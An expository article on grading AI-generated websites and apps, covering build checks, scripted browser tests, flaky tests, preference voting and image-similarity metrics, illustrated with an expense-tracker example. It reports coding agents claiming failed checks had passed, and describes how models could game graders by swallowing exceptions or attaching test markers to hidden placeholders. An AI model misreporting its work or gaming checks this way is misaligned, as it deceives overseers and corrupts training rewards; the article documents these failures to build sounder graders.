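# Grading AI-Generated Websites, Games, 3D Scenes and Visualisations, and Detecting Faked Implementations

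## What a grader of web artifacts has to decide

Given a short request, large language models can write complete pieces of web software, such as a company's home page, a dashboard, a chess game, a 3D scene or a chart that responds to the mouse. An artifact is a runnable piece of web software written by a model. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *ArtifactsBench* (2025) uses the word similarly, for a self-contained executable unit that combines code, visuals and interaction. A grader is the whole automated procedure that gives an artifact a score or a pass/fail verdict. Model developers use graders to compare models, filter training examples and provide the reward signal in training.

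Arena, a company that runs public voting on AI models, sorted more than 250,000 web development prompts from five months into seven overlapping categories. Requests modelled on a known site or product were the most common, at about 29%, and simulations made up about 15.3%. The other five categories were marketing sites, data tools, consumer apps, games and editing tools. One user asked for a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows and a taskbar clock. Nearly all of these requests concern both how the result looks and how it behaves, so a grader has to judge both.

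### The expense tracker

Consider this request:

> Build a one-page expense tracker. I need a form with a description, an amount and a category, a running total, and a bar chart of spending by category. Start it with two sample expenses: $40 of groceries under Food and a $30 bus pass under Transport. The total and the chart should update whenever I add an expense, and the form should refuse an empty or negative amount. Make it look clean and modern.

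Suppose three models answer it. The plain tracker has the browser's default font and grey buttons, but it works. When a visitor enters a $12.50 lunch under Food, the total goes from $70.00 to $82.50 and the Food bar grows from $40.00 to $52.50. The polished tracker has well-chosen type, soft shadows, a colourful chart and an Add button that darkens under the cursor, but its controls do nothing. The model wrote "$70.00" into the page as fixed text and drew the two bars as fixed shapes, so entering the lunch changes neither the total nor the bars. The unbuildable tracker has sound logic and decent styling in its source files, but one file imports a charting library that the model left off the project's list of packages, so compilation fails and the visitor gets no tracker.

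The standard tool for grading generated code is the unit test, a short program that calls one function with a fixed input and compares the result with a fixed answer. It suits a request like "write a function that sorts a list". The expense tracker request names no function, so a unit test has nothing to call. A benchmark can supply the names in its prompts. According to *Asuka-Bench* (2026), FrontendBench pairs 148 prompts with scripted browser tests, and the prompts specify the identifiers of page elements so that the tests can find them. *Asuka-Bench* argues that realistic user requests don't include such details. Even when the names are specified, a correct addition function is no evidence that the Add button calls it, or that the chart doesn't cover the button. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, points out that front-end code can run without errors and still produce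 an ugly page, a broken animation or the wrong response to a click.

A single screenshot misses different things because it records only one state of one page. It leaves out dropdown menus, dialogs, content that appears on scrolling and everything that follows a click. For example, the plain tracker and the polished tracker show the same total and the same two bars before anyone types anything.

### From source files to a response to input

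Between the request and somebody's use of the page, an artifact goes through several stages, and each leaves different evidence.

The model first writes source files: HTML for content, CSS for styling, JavaScript (or TypeScript, which compiles to JavaScript) for behaviour, and often a manifest that lists outside packages. A program can check these files for syntax errors and bad practice without running them, and a model can read them. *WebCoderBench* (2026) defines 24 metrics and marks each one by its input, code or screenshot, and by whether it needs a rendered page. Its metrics for functional correctness and for functional and visual alignment with the request need only code, while its metric for visual harmony needs a rendered screenshot. A verdict from code alone is a prediction about what the code will do or look like once it runs. For the polished tracker the prediction is easy, since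 the source contains no code that adds anything. Prediction gets harder as the code grows and has more state to track. The Qwen Team single out form validation, dynamic routing and stateful interactions as things that code inspection alone cannot reliably verify.

The next step is the build, which installs the packages, compiles the sources into files that a browser can load, and usually starts a local server, though an artifact in a single HTML file skips most of this. The build produces an exit code and a log, which are among the least ambiguous evidence a grader will get. For the unbuildable tracker, the grader has only these and the source, because there is no working page.

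A browser parses a page's HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a live tree of page elements that a program can read and act on. Scripts then alter this tree, and with many modern frameworks they create most of it, so the HTML that a server sends can be nearly empty even when the finished page is full. Graders therefore use a headless browser, a real browser that a program runs without a visible window, often through a library called Playwright. *WebHarbor* (2026), a project in which coding agents clone live websites, has its agents drive a real Chromium browser and capture the DOM after the page's scripts have run. Its instructions rule out downloading the source instead.

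A grader can use the DOM to check a page's structure exactly, such as whether there is a field for the amount or whether the element for the total contains "$70.00". Browsers also derive an accessibility tree from the DOM, and a grader can use it to find the controls. This tree is the simplified outline of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers rely on. The DOM can't always show how the page looks, however. If a script draws the bar chart on a canvas, a blank drawing surface inside the page, the DOM contains one canvas element regardless of what is drawn on it.

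The browser then uses the DOM and the styles to lay out the page and paint it as pixels. These pixels are the rendered output, as distinct from the source code. A screenshot can reveal overlapping boxes, unreadable contrast, or a chart that failed to draw. Screenshots vary with window size and the moment of capture, so a grader has to keep both constant to produce repeatable scores.

The last stage is the response to input. A click or a keystroke triggers a script, the script changes the program's state, and the DOM and the pixels change with it. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) tests this with a Playwright probe that finds the interactive elements, applies predefined actions, and looks for changes in the DOM. Its Interaction Rate is the share of applications in which at least one action triggers at least one change. The test takes little compute and gives the same result each time, but an application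 can pass even if a click only switches a button's colour class or changes a total to the wrong number. *I-WebGenBench* therefore also has a vision-language model score screenshots from the probing, partly on whether the updates are meaningful. To judge that, the model needs some account of what should have happened.

### What the artifact has to match

The target is whatever the artifact has to match or do. It can be a text request, a screenshot, a video or a working reference, and its form limits which checks make sense.

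The request for the expense tracker is a text target that leaves the appearance almost entirely open. Two good trackers may look nothing alike, so similarity to an image is useless as a measure. The grader can still run a build check, but it has to derive any other requirements from the text. According to *Asuka-Bench*, WebGen-Bench has GPT-4o write test cases in ordinary language from the request and sends a web-browsing agent to carry them out on the page. That removes the need for fixed identifiers, but a model now decides both what to test and whether the test succeeded. Text can also name a visual target, such as the Windows 95 desktop, and then the grader needs either a picture of the original or a judge that can assess the likeness without one.

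A target screenshot specifies how one state looks but not how the artifact behaves. The grader can compare structure, colour and layout with the original, or match elements by parsing the DOM, but it can't assess function this way. A screenshot of an expense tracker, for example, would show an Add button but not how the tracker should handle negative amounts. Some benchmarks therefore supply written workflows along with the pictures. *InterWebCoder* (2026) explains that Vision2Web scores each rendered page against a prototype image, separately scores workflows that come with test objectives, guided actions and validation criteria, and averages the two results.

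A video of somebody using a page specifies both appearance and behaviour, but only along the path that the person took. *IWR-Bench* (2025) executes the sequence of actions on the generated page and has a model judge screenshots from before and after each action. It also scores visual fidelity at marked steps, but not where the visual change is trivial or random. *Video2Code* (2026) cuts the recording at the timestamps of the user's actions and checks each piece for the expected change of state and for visual similarity. Both exclude states that the page fails to reach from these visual comparisons, since there is nothing sensible to compare. A page that reaches only one checkpoint out of ten, and looks right there, can therefore earn a high visual score, so the functional score has to account for the nine failures. *IWR-Bench* gives function 70% of the final score and appearance 30%. *Video2Code*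 also compares the opening page with the first frame of the video.

A working reference lets the grader check the most, because the grader can perform any action on both the reference and the artifact and compare the results. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) does a version of this by aligning the states that the generated page passes through with those of the reference. The practical difficulty is keeping the reference constant, because a live website changes with the time, the visitor's language and the window size. *WebHarbor*'s instructions therefore require a record of the capture time, locale, time zone and viewport, and a frozen copy of the database behind the clone.

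Benchmarks also mix these forms. WebCompass, according to *ProductWebBench* (2026), covers text, image and video targets. In *ProductWebBench*, a simulated user adds requirements in stages, and at each later checkpoint the grader replays every state that the site has already passed. If the owner of the expense tracker later asked for a monthly budget, this kind of grader would check that the total still updates.

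### Wrong verdicts

A grader that works through separate requirements marks each one as met or not met, and it can be wrong in either direction. A false positive is a requirement that the grader marks as met although the artifact does not meet it. A false negative is the reverse. Suppose careful human testers have established the truth about 100 requirements, taken from many artifacts, and a grader has judged the same 100. The numbers are invented:

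| Grader's verdict | Truly met | Truly not met | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Met" | 54 | 18 (false positives) | 72 |
| "Not met" | 6 (false negatives) | 22 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Precision is the share of "met" verdicts that are right, here 54/72, or 75%. Recall is the share of truly met requirements that the grader marks as met, here 54/60, or 90%. The grader is right 76 times out of 100, but that figure doesn't show that it is too lenient, marking 72 requirements as met when only 60 are.

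Raising precision often lowers recall, and vice versa. A grader that marked all 100 requirements as met would have perfect recall and 60% precision. The Qwen Team report a milder trade-off in a model that checks whether software-repair tasks have clear instructions. Adding worked examples to its prompt raised precision from 95.5% to 100% but lowered recall from 92.2% to 85.7%. Which error matters more depends on how the grade is used. Errors that affect all models about equally may leave a ranking intact. Both kinds of error harm training, because false positives reinforce wrong behaviour and false negatives penalise right behaviour.

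The obvious risk with the polished tracker is a false positive on the total and the chart. The plain tracker risks false negatives if a judge mistakes bare styling for poor work. For the unbuildable tracker, a grader has to decide how much credit sound logic deserves when nobody can run it, and a table of counts can't settle that.

### Votes on paired pages

Precision and recall presuppose somebody who knows which requirements an artifact truly meets. For overall quality, researchers more often use human preference as the standard, and the best-known source of it is WebDev Arena, which Arena launched in December 2024. A visitor types a prompt, two models each build an application, and the visitor tries both and votes for the better one. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength *s<sub>i</sub>* such that

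P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / (exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) + exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*)).

The visitor's single vote covers every aspect of the result. About 18% of votes were "both bad", which Arena attributes largely to missing dependencies, faulty state management and compilation errors. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that applications with errors are still shown to voters. A vote against the unbuildable tracker would look the same in the data as a vote against an ugly one. Many visitors also clicked the site's sample prompts. Removing duplicates cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, though the ranking hardly changed.

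The successor is Code Arena, part of the company's wider voting platform. (Epoch AI instead lists the old arena under Text Arena.) In Code Arena, models work as agents that create and edit files, and voters weigh functionality, usability and fidelity along with taste, according to *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, published under the company's earlier name, LMArena. Code Arena started a new leaderboard without the old votes. On 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) listed 391,241 votes on 90 models for web development, with a separate leaderboard for building from images.

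Even at that scale, the method is slow to separate close models. For the last full week of November 2026, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a front-end score of 1822 ± 15 from 2,159 votes and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 1820 ± 11 from 5,121, so the two are tied within the margin of error. That margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so confirming a true two-point gap would take hundreds of thousands more votes. Larger gaps are easier to detect. If the scores follow the usual Elo convention, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, the leader would beat the model in 30th place, at 1637, about three times in four.

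A developer who needs to grade thousands of training outputs can't wait for people to vote on each one. Automated graders are meant to approximate those votes. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) call human evaluation a direct measure of quality and test their own grader against it. On 197 sessions from an internal arena, the grader agreed with the human preference 85.3% of the time. Agreement generally rose as the gap between the scores of the two applications being compared widened.

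Voters are also a fallible standard. The Qwen Team found that human evaluators agreed with one another more when they had a well-designed checklist, in part because it made them less likely to prefer visually impressive pages that did not work. A grader could therefore closely match voters who had no checklist and still prefer the polished tracker because it looks impressive.

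## Checks that need no model: building, loading and scripted tests

A build check can reject the tracker that doesn't build without assessing its quality. Such checks take little compute and give the same result under the same conditions. A grader usually runs them first and calls a model only for the artifacts that pass.

*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 50 projects, each a chain of 20 tasks that build on one another. For each task, the evaluation program follows a typical sequence: it writes the model's files to disk, sets up the environment, builds the project and runs scripted browser tests through Playwright, with an average of 3.6 tests per task. If the build or a test fails, the model receives the error text and gets one more attempt.

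### From installation to a served page

The build starts with a package manager downloading the packages listed in the manifest. This step fails if the model has invented a package or asked for conflicting versions. The unbuildable tracker passes it because nothing in its manifest is wrong, then fails to compile because the charting library is missing. Keeping a separate exit code and log for each step lets the grader distinguish a bad manifest from bad code.

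Some artifacts have no build step that could fail. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) had four models complete the same 180 tasks with the React framework, with the Vue framework, and in plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript. All four models scored highest with plain code when they generated or edited a site, which the paper attributes partly to the absence of build tools and framework-specific syntax. The advantage shrank when they repaired a fault. A benchmark that prescribes a framework therefore also measures how well the model handles that framework's tools.

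After compilation, the grader starts a server and requests the page until it gets a response or a time limit expires. This requires the start command and the port, and *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both in the task. In this benchmark, coding agents turn designs from Figma, a design tool, into complete applications with an interface, a server and a database. A web application has to start with one command in Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, and then return a success status on its port. The agent also has to list the URL of every page, because the grader navigates by URL. Before declaring the work finished, the agent is supposed to delete the old database and start the application from scratch, because the application might otherwise depend on data left over from the agent's session.

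A success status from the server proves little by itself, because the server may have delivered a nearly empty HTML file whose script then crashes, or the interface may work while the database behind it is empty. Guo and colleagues found backend faults like this in their mobile track, where agents build Android applications. In 2.9% of the deliveries that went through backend evaluation, the configuration mounted an empty directory in place of the script that should have initialised the database. (Docker can create such a directory itself when a configuration points to a file that doesn't exist.) Other deliveries had incomplete database schemas, invalid SQL comments or no Dockerfile. Most of these faults might not show in a screenshot of the opening screen.

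The grader also has to run these checks itself rather than rely on the model's report. In 8.3% of the development records that Guo and colleagues audited, the agent saw a check fail and then claimed that it had passed. One agent building a job board wrote a verification script that stopped early because the download tool `wget` was missing. The agent's closing message still reported that the login and page checks had succeeded.

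Deployment failures are now uncommon for strong models. Liu and colleagues could not deploy 9 of the 369 applications (2.4%) that Claude Opus 5 generated, because of missing files, deployment errors and wrong port declarations. A build check that nearly every application passes does little to rank such models, but it is still a useful filter. GLM-5's developers, for example, report its build success rate separately from its other scores.

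Lei and colleagues would give the unbuildable tracker zero for function and appearance and count only its executability score. Guo and colleagues give zero to every component of an application that doesn't launch, and some training set-ups give zero reward to a page that doesn't render. These rules match what a visitor gets, but they treat a project with one line missing from its manifest like an empty project. *Web-Bench* allows a second attempt, which partly separates the two cases. The error log would show that the charting library is missing, and most models could probably add it.

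### Errors after the page loads

A page that builds can still throw errors, and a headless browser can record them. The grader has to attach its listeners before it opens the page, or it will miss the earliest errors. It normally collects console messages, uncaught exceptions and failed requests. A browser library may report requests that get no response separately from those that get an error status such as 404.

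The simplest use of these records is a smoke test, a quick pass over many pages that looks only for gross failures. *RecreationWorld* (2026) records a run in which an agent working on a version of the webpack documentation site visited 30 routes and checked the title, main heading, content length and number of console errors. All 30 passed. The polished tracker would also pass, since a page with no working code has little that can throw an error.

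Which errors should count is harder to decide. Suppose the plain tracker produces four entries in its log:

- The server has no copy of the web font. The browser uses another typeface, and everything still works.
- The framework prints a warning about how the code builds its list of expenses. The visitor never sees it.
- The click handler for the Add button throws an exception. JavaScript abandons the rest of the handler, so if the exception comes before the line that updates the total, the expense is lost.
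- The request for a charting library on another company's server fails. The page has no chart, but the fault may lie with a test machine that blocks outside connections.

A grader that only counted entries would treat the font and the click handler alike. An exception in a handler can also be harmless, for instance if it comes from a line that records visitor statistics after the total and the chart have updated. It makes more sense to record when each error happened and which action preceded it, then check whether the error caused a requirement to fail. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) comes close to this by instructing its testing agent to check for JavaScript errors if the page's behaviour seems off. Other graders weight errors by their consequences, as Cookie-Bench does with severity-based deductions. Error counts would also be a poor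 training signal, because a model could bring the count to zero by wrapping every function in code that catches exceptions and does nothing with them.

A blank page is the clearest failure after loading. In React, for example, an uncaught exception during rendering removes the whole interface, even if the build succeeded and the server returned a success status. A grader can detect this by looking for visible elements in the DOM and variation in the pixels. Liu and colleagues use the density of foreground content and edges to filter out blank and partly loaded frames before they choose screenshots for judging. Used as a pass/fail test, such a threshold can give the wrong result, because a night sky in a 3D scene may be almost entirely black, while a page stuck on a loading spinner isn't blank. The grader should check again after a few seconds and use the log as well as the pixels.

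Lei and colleagues distinguish two kinds of partly working page. If some components never render, they reduce the executability score in proportion, judge the appearance of what is visible, and judge function only on the components the grader can reach. If the page renders and then crashes during use, they score executability and appearance on the initial view and give zero to functional items the grader can no longer test. Under these rules, a tracker whose chart never appears could get a higher functional score than one whose chart appears and then crashes the page, and the executability deduction for the missing chart only partly makes up for this.

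### Faults of the test machine

The same log line can come from a bad artifact or a bad test machine. The package registry may be offline, the machine may run out of memory, or a firewall may block the charting library. If the grader scores these runs as failures, it produces false negatives that randomly lower the score of whichever model was being tested.

One remedy is for the grader to keep a small project that is known to work and run it on the same machine as a control. If the control also fails, the grader discards the result and repeats the run. Rerunning a failed build in a fresh container separates temporary faults from permanent ones. Lei and colleagues set a time limit for each task to stop infinite loops. Such limits need similar care, because on an overloaded machine a tight limit will also reject slow, correct pages.

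The grader's own tools can fail too. Liu and colleagues insert counters into each application's code to measure how much of it their agent has exercised. The insertion failed for 7 of 6,273 applications. Four used a form of JSX (React's mix of JavaScript and HTML) that the tool didn't support, two had a folder structure in which the tool couldn't find the project, and the counters pushed one over a size limit. These failures aren't evidence against the applications, so the grader still tested them, but without coverage data. The team also confirmed that all 360 deployable applications from Claude Opus 5 still deployed with the counters in place. They didn't test whether the counters changed the applications' behaviour, and relied on the tool's long record instead.

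A test can also fail because the test script is faulty, especially if a model wrote it. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) treats a syntax error as a fault in the script, not the page. It returns the error message to the model that wrote the script, repeats this until the script can run, and only then considers the outcome on the page.

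### Find, act and compare

A scripted test finds an element, performs an action on it and compares the resulting state with an expected value. For the expense tracker, a test could run as follows:

```text
open the page in a fresh browser, 1280 x 800 pixels
total     = the number next to the label "Total"
food      = the bar labelled "Food"
transport = the bar labelled "Transport"
```

check that total is 70.00

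type "Lunch" into the field labelled "Description"
type "12.50" into the field labelled "Amount"
choose "Food" from the list labelled "Category"
click the button named "Add"

wait up to 2 seconds for total to be 82.50, else FAIL
wait up to 2 seconds for height(food) / height(transport)
    to be within 0.02 of 1.75, else FAIL

fill in the form again, with "-5" as the amount
try to click the button named "Add"
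for 1 second, check that total remains 82.50, else FAIL
```

The polished tracker passes the opening check because its fixed text reads $70.00, but fails when the total should reach $82.50. The plain tracker passes every check. The test compares the ratio of the bars' heights because the request doesn't say how tall they should be. The ratio should be 40/30, or about 1.33, at the start and 52.50/30, or 1.75, after the lunch is added. This comparison works only if the bars are vertical, start from zero and are separate elements in the DOM. For a chart on a canvas, the script would have to measure pixels instead.

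The test of the refusal can pass a broken tracker or fail a working one. If the last step only checked that the total stayed the same, without naming $82.50, the polished tracker would pass because its total never changes. The refusal should therefore earn credit only if the tracker has already accepted a valid expense. A working tracker can fail if it disables the Add button while the amount is negative, because Playwright normally waits for a button to become enabled before clicking it. The click then times out, and a careless script would report a failure although the tracker did what the user asked.

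A script can run to the end without crashing and still test nothing, so it should include comparisons that check the state the user cares about. For this reason, *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* adds a final step in which a model checks whether the page has reached the intended state.

Tests with several steps also need a rule for what happens after a failure. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026) replays a sequence of reference actions on the generated page and takes a screenshot after each successful action. It skips everything after the first failed action, since a real visitor couldn't get any further. The drawback is that an early fault leaves all the later steps untested.

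*Web-Bench* has the same property on a larger scale. Its main score is the share of tasks for which a model passes all the tests on its first attempt, counting only tasks before its first failure. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, it passes an average of 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰, or about 7.9 of the 20 tasks, before it fails, so its expected score is about 40%. At 95% per task, the expected score is 61%. The score fairly measures how far a model gets unaided, but it exaggerates differences in reliability on single tasks.

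### When the page uses other names

The script above looks for a button named "Add", but the button in a correct tracker might be labelled "Save expense" or show only a plus sign. Many scripts are stricter and use a fixed selector, such as one that matches the identifier `add-expense`. If the model gave its button the identifier `submitBtn` instead, the script finds nothing and fails a page that works.

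When Xu and colleagues calibrate each project, they look for tests that are too strict or too loose, ambiguous descriptions, and conflicts between a description and its tests. Each project also comes with a finished solution, and a test that rejects it is wrong. But running the tests on it won't reveal an overly strict selector if the same engineers chose the solution's names and wrote the tests.

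The most direct remedy is to require the names. Guo and colleagues mark certain elements in the task description and tell the agent to copy each marker exactly into an attribute called `data-testid`. If the marker is "google", "google-signin" violates the requirement. When an element repeats, as in a grid of product cards, every copy carries the same marker and the grader tells them apart by position. The mobile instructions forbid attaching a marker to a hidden or empty placeholder, which would be an easy way to pass the lookup. Required names make the test reliable, but they reveal which elements the grader checks, and a misspelled name counts as a broken feature.

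Role-based lookup avoids most of this by using the information the page already provides for screen readers. The script looks for a button whose accessible name contains "add" or "save", regardless of its identifier or its place on the page. *WebTestBench* (2026) has its testing agent rely on text, identifiers, classes and accessibility roles in the DOM, and rules out screenshots. Role-based lookup fails when the model has built the button from a generic box with a click handler, because the box has no role. That is a defect for people who use screen readers. It is less clear whether the tracker's Add feature should be marked as failed, since a mouse user would notice nothing. A DOM check can also pass when the user can't see the result, for instance if the total updates correctly but sits behind the chart. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* therefore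 has its agent prioritise changes that are visible in screenshots.

A grader can also adjust the script to the page. Lei and colleagues let an agent change the selectors after a failed test, but not the assertions. The agent can look for `submitBtn` instead of `add-expense`, but it can't accept a total of $70.00 that the test rejected. *WatchPoint* (2026) has a model write a diagnostic script after a failed Playwright test. The script reads the actual state of the page to find out why the assertion failed. This is meant to help a coding agent repair its work, but the same information would help a grader distinguish a missing button from a renamed one. Both methods need a model, if only to find elements.

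### Annotated components

*VISTA* combines required names with human annotation. Annotators marked 8,487 interactive components in the designs for ten web and eight Android applications. Each annotation records where the component belongs, what kind of interaction it should support and, where relevant, which page it should open. Only four to six elements on a typical web page have a required name. The evaluator matches the other annotations to elements in the running application by position and type, using the named elements to help align the two.

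The evaluator then runs a probe that suits the component: it types into a field, flips a switch, or clicks a link and looks for the new content. Each component *i* gets a localization score *L<sub>i</sub>* for its match with the design and a behaviour score *B<sub>i</sub>* for its response, both between 0 and 1. The joint score for *n* scored components is

*S* = (*L*<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub>*B*<sub>2</sub> + … + *L<sub>n</sub>B<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*.

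Because the score multiplies *L* by *B* for each control before averaging, a well-placed button that does nothing contributes zero. If the polished tracker had been built to a design of this kind, its Add button might have *L* = 1 and *B* = 0. Its text fields would still earn credit because they accept typing. The probes test controls one at a time, so checking whether the typed amount reaches the total requires a longer test.

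Guo and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a model and a coding tool. On the web, 13 of them scored lower on behaviour than on localization, with means of 0.543 for behaviour and 0.642 for localization. Grok 4.6 had the best joint score on the web (0.553), and GPT-6 Astra had the best on mobile (0.378).

In an audit of 12 systems, the probe detected no response from at least one control in 90.1% of the scored web deliveries. That figure may overstate the problem, because the probe can miss genuine responses and applications have many controls. An application in the web track has about 325 annotated components on average, although the score leaves out some of the clickable ones. If the evaluator probed 200 controls and missed a genuine response 1% of the time, independently for each control, it would report at least one unresponsive control in 87% of flawless applications. The mean behaviour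 score is a better guide to how much of an application works.

The probes also needed correction. At first, the evaluator counted a navigation click as successful if the page's URL changed. But many applications replace the content without changing the URL, and some change the URL but show a fallback page. People inspected 24 controls using screenshots from before and after the action. The URL rule agreed with them on 50% of the controls, while a rule that looks for the expected change in content agreed on 88%. The sample is small, but the URL rule fails for an obvious reason that would affect any grader using it.

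### Unstable verdicts

A scripted test should give the same verdict on the same artifact every time. In practice the page, the browser and the machine all have moving parts, and a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails is called flaky. The usual causes have well-known remedies:

| Cause | Example in the expense tracker | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | The script reads the total before the page has updated it | Wait for the expected value, up to a limit |
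| Animation | The script measures the Food bar while it is still growing | Turn animations off, or wait until the height stops changing |
| Random numbers | The chart picks new colours on each visit, so screenshots differ | Replace the browser's random function with one that repeats the same sequence |
| Clock | A "this month" total loses the sample expenses when the month ends | Set the browser's clock to a fixed date |
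| Screen size | In a narrow window, the form moves behind a menu button | Fix the window size, and test other sizes separately |
| Saved data | The lunch from the previous run is still in storage, so the total starts at $82.50 | Use a fresh browser profile for every run |

Waiting for a condition is better than using a fixed delay, which is too short on a slow machine and wastes time on a fast one. The test for negative amounts is the exception, because the script must keep checking the page for a set period to show that nothing happens. Freezing the clock completely can stop timers and animations, so for a game or a simulation the script has to advance the clock in steps.

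Ignoring a difference between snapshots is sometimes easier than preventing it. Liu and colleagues replace timestamps and clock strings with fixed placeholders before checking whether two snapshots show the same application state. Otherwise, a page with a running clock would seem to enter a new state every second. This method is suitable only when the time is irrelevant to the comparison, since it would hide a fault such as a broken stopwatch.

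Repeating the test helps with any remaining instability, but the rule for combining the runs matters. Suppose a correct page passes a flaky test 90% of the time, and a broken page passes it 5% of the time by luck. With three independent runs, if one pass is enough, the correct page is accepted 99.9% of the time and the broken one 14.3% of the time. If at least two passes are required, those rates fall to 97.2% and 0.7%. This majority rule is usually safer for training, where a model can exploit a lenient test. Neither rule helps if the test is wrong in the same way on every run.

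### Following a reference from state to state

Writing separate assertions for every page takes a lot of work. When a working reference exists, the grader can instead record what happens there and look for the same sequence on the generated page. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* does this in WebIGBench, a benchmark with 103 pages from real websites and 871 recorded actions, including clicks, typing and scrolling. The procedure still uses models, with a browser agent performing the actions and a language model matching them, but the resulting measures are simple counts.

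People wrote a task for each page, and the agent carried it out on the original site while the system saved every action and a screenshot of the resulting state. The model under test receives the screenshots, along with the list of actions in one condition, and writes a page. The same agent then attempts the same task on that page. Its actions may differ in number or order from the reference actions, so the matcher pairs each reference action with the action on the generated page that best corresponds to it, or marks it as unmatched. Each match also pairs the two resulting screenshots, which aligns the states.

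WebIGBench derives three functional measures from the result. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches its closing "done" action within twice the number of reference steps. The action completion rate is the average share of reference actions that have a match. The step cost is the number of steps the agent took divided by the number in the reference, kept between 1 and 2. If the reference has nine actions and the agent takes twelve, seven of which match, the completion rate for that task is 7/9, or 78%, and the step cost is 12/9, or 1.33.

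The agent adds some uncertainty to these figures because it marks its own tasks as done and may miss a button that a person would see at once. To limit this, the benchmark includes only tasks that the agent can complete on the original site. The matching seems fairly robust. In a comparison of four matching models on 68 pages, pairs of them made the same decision for 90.4% of the reference steps, and the completion rate varied only between 61.9% and 66.1%.

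The score also depends on how a grader counts runs without a result. With the list of actions, Grok-4's 49 successes give it a success rate of 47.6% over all 103 pages but 53.3% over the 92 pages with a valid evaluation. The reported completion rate is 73.0% under either count, which suggests that it always leaves out the eleven missing pages. Excluding a missing run inflates the score if the model produced nothing usable, but including it is unfair to the model if the test machine failed.

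Fixed rules sort the failures into four types: no output, code that fails to run, behaviour that differs from the reference, and reaching the step limit. Code that fails to run was rare for all six models, which date from 2025. A separate program searched the matcher's written explanations of 959 failed runs for likely causes. It attributed 45.4% of the failures to an element that was missing or that the agent couldn't find, and 7.4% to a blank page. Blank pages were concentrated in GLM-4.5V, where they made up more than a fifth of the failures. People also labelled 50 explanations, and the program agreed with them on 84%.

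WebIGBench scores appearance by comparing the paired screenshots on overall content, structure and text. It reports each score for the matched pairs alone and for the full sequence, reusing the last available screenshot for any state the run never reached. Without the list of actions, GPT-5 scored 0.71 for content similarity on matched pairs and 0.40 on the full sequence. Adding the list raised its success rate from 31% to 60%, while content similarity on matched pairs fell slightly to 0.70.

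## Measuring similarity to a target image

When the target is a screenshot, a grader can render the artifact in a window of the same size and compare the two images. WebIGBench does this for every pair of aligned states, while many benchmarks do it only for the opening page. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) separates two aims in turning pictures into code: the rendered output should match the picture, and the running code should behave as the picture implies. Image similarity measures only the first, so Vision2Web, for example, also scores workflows.

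### Counting pixels

The simplest measure is the share of matching pixels. If *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the colours of pixel *i* in the target and in the artifact, and each image has *N* pixels, then

match = (number of pixels with *x<sub>i</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>*) / *N*.

Suppose the target is a white page on which black text covers 5% of the pixels. One model produces a blank page, which matches the 95% of pixels that are white. Another model writes every word correctly but puts the text too low, so that no letter overlaps the original text. Its page is wrong on the 5% of pixels where the text should be and on another 5% where the text is now, so it matches only 90% and scores lower than the blank page.

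Mean absolute error measures the size of each difference instead of only its presence:

MAE = (|*x*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*x<sub>N</sub>* − *y<sub>N</sub>*|) / *N*,

with black as 0 and white as 1. This helps with near misses in colour. If a third model reproduces the page exactly but makes the background one step darker on a scale of 256 levels, only 5% of the pixels match, yet the mean absolute error is just 0.004. It doesn't help with the blank page, whose error of 0.05 is half that of the displaced text. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic version of the mean squared error, keeps the same order, with 13 decibels for the blank page and 10 for the displaced text (higher is better).

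Both measures treat every pixel separately, and most of a typical web page is background. Displacement is also very common, because one extra line in a heading pushes down everything below it. Pixel comparison works best when a developer checks a page against an earlier version of itself and expects the two to be identical. It mostly measures alignment when used to compare a target with a newly written page, and it can't detect an artifact that merely displays a copy of the target image.

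### Comparing small windows

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For a window *x* in the target and the window *y* at the same place in the artifact,

SSIM(*x*, *y*) = [(2*μ<sub>x</sub>μ<sub>y</sub>* + *C*<sub>1</sub>) / (*μ<sub>x</sub>*² + *μ<sub>y</sub>*² + *C*<sub>1</sub>)] × [(2*σ<sub>xy</sub>* + *C*<sub>2</sub>) / (*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*² + *C*<sub>2</sub>)].

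Here *μ* is the mean brightness of a window, *σ*² is its variance, and *σ<sub>xy</sub>* is the covariance of the two windows. The constants prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The grader averages the result over all windows.

In the example, suppose the text lies in a band that fills a quarter of the page, and ink covers a fifth of the band's pixels. On the blank page, the windows in the band have no variance, so their SSIM is below 0.01. The rest of the page matches perfectly, so the average is about 0.75 (ignoring the few windows that straddle the edge of the band). This is an improvement on 95%, because the missing text now lowers the score by a quarter.

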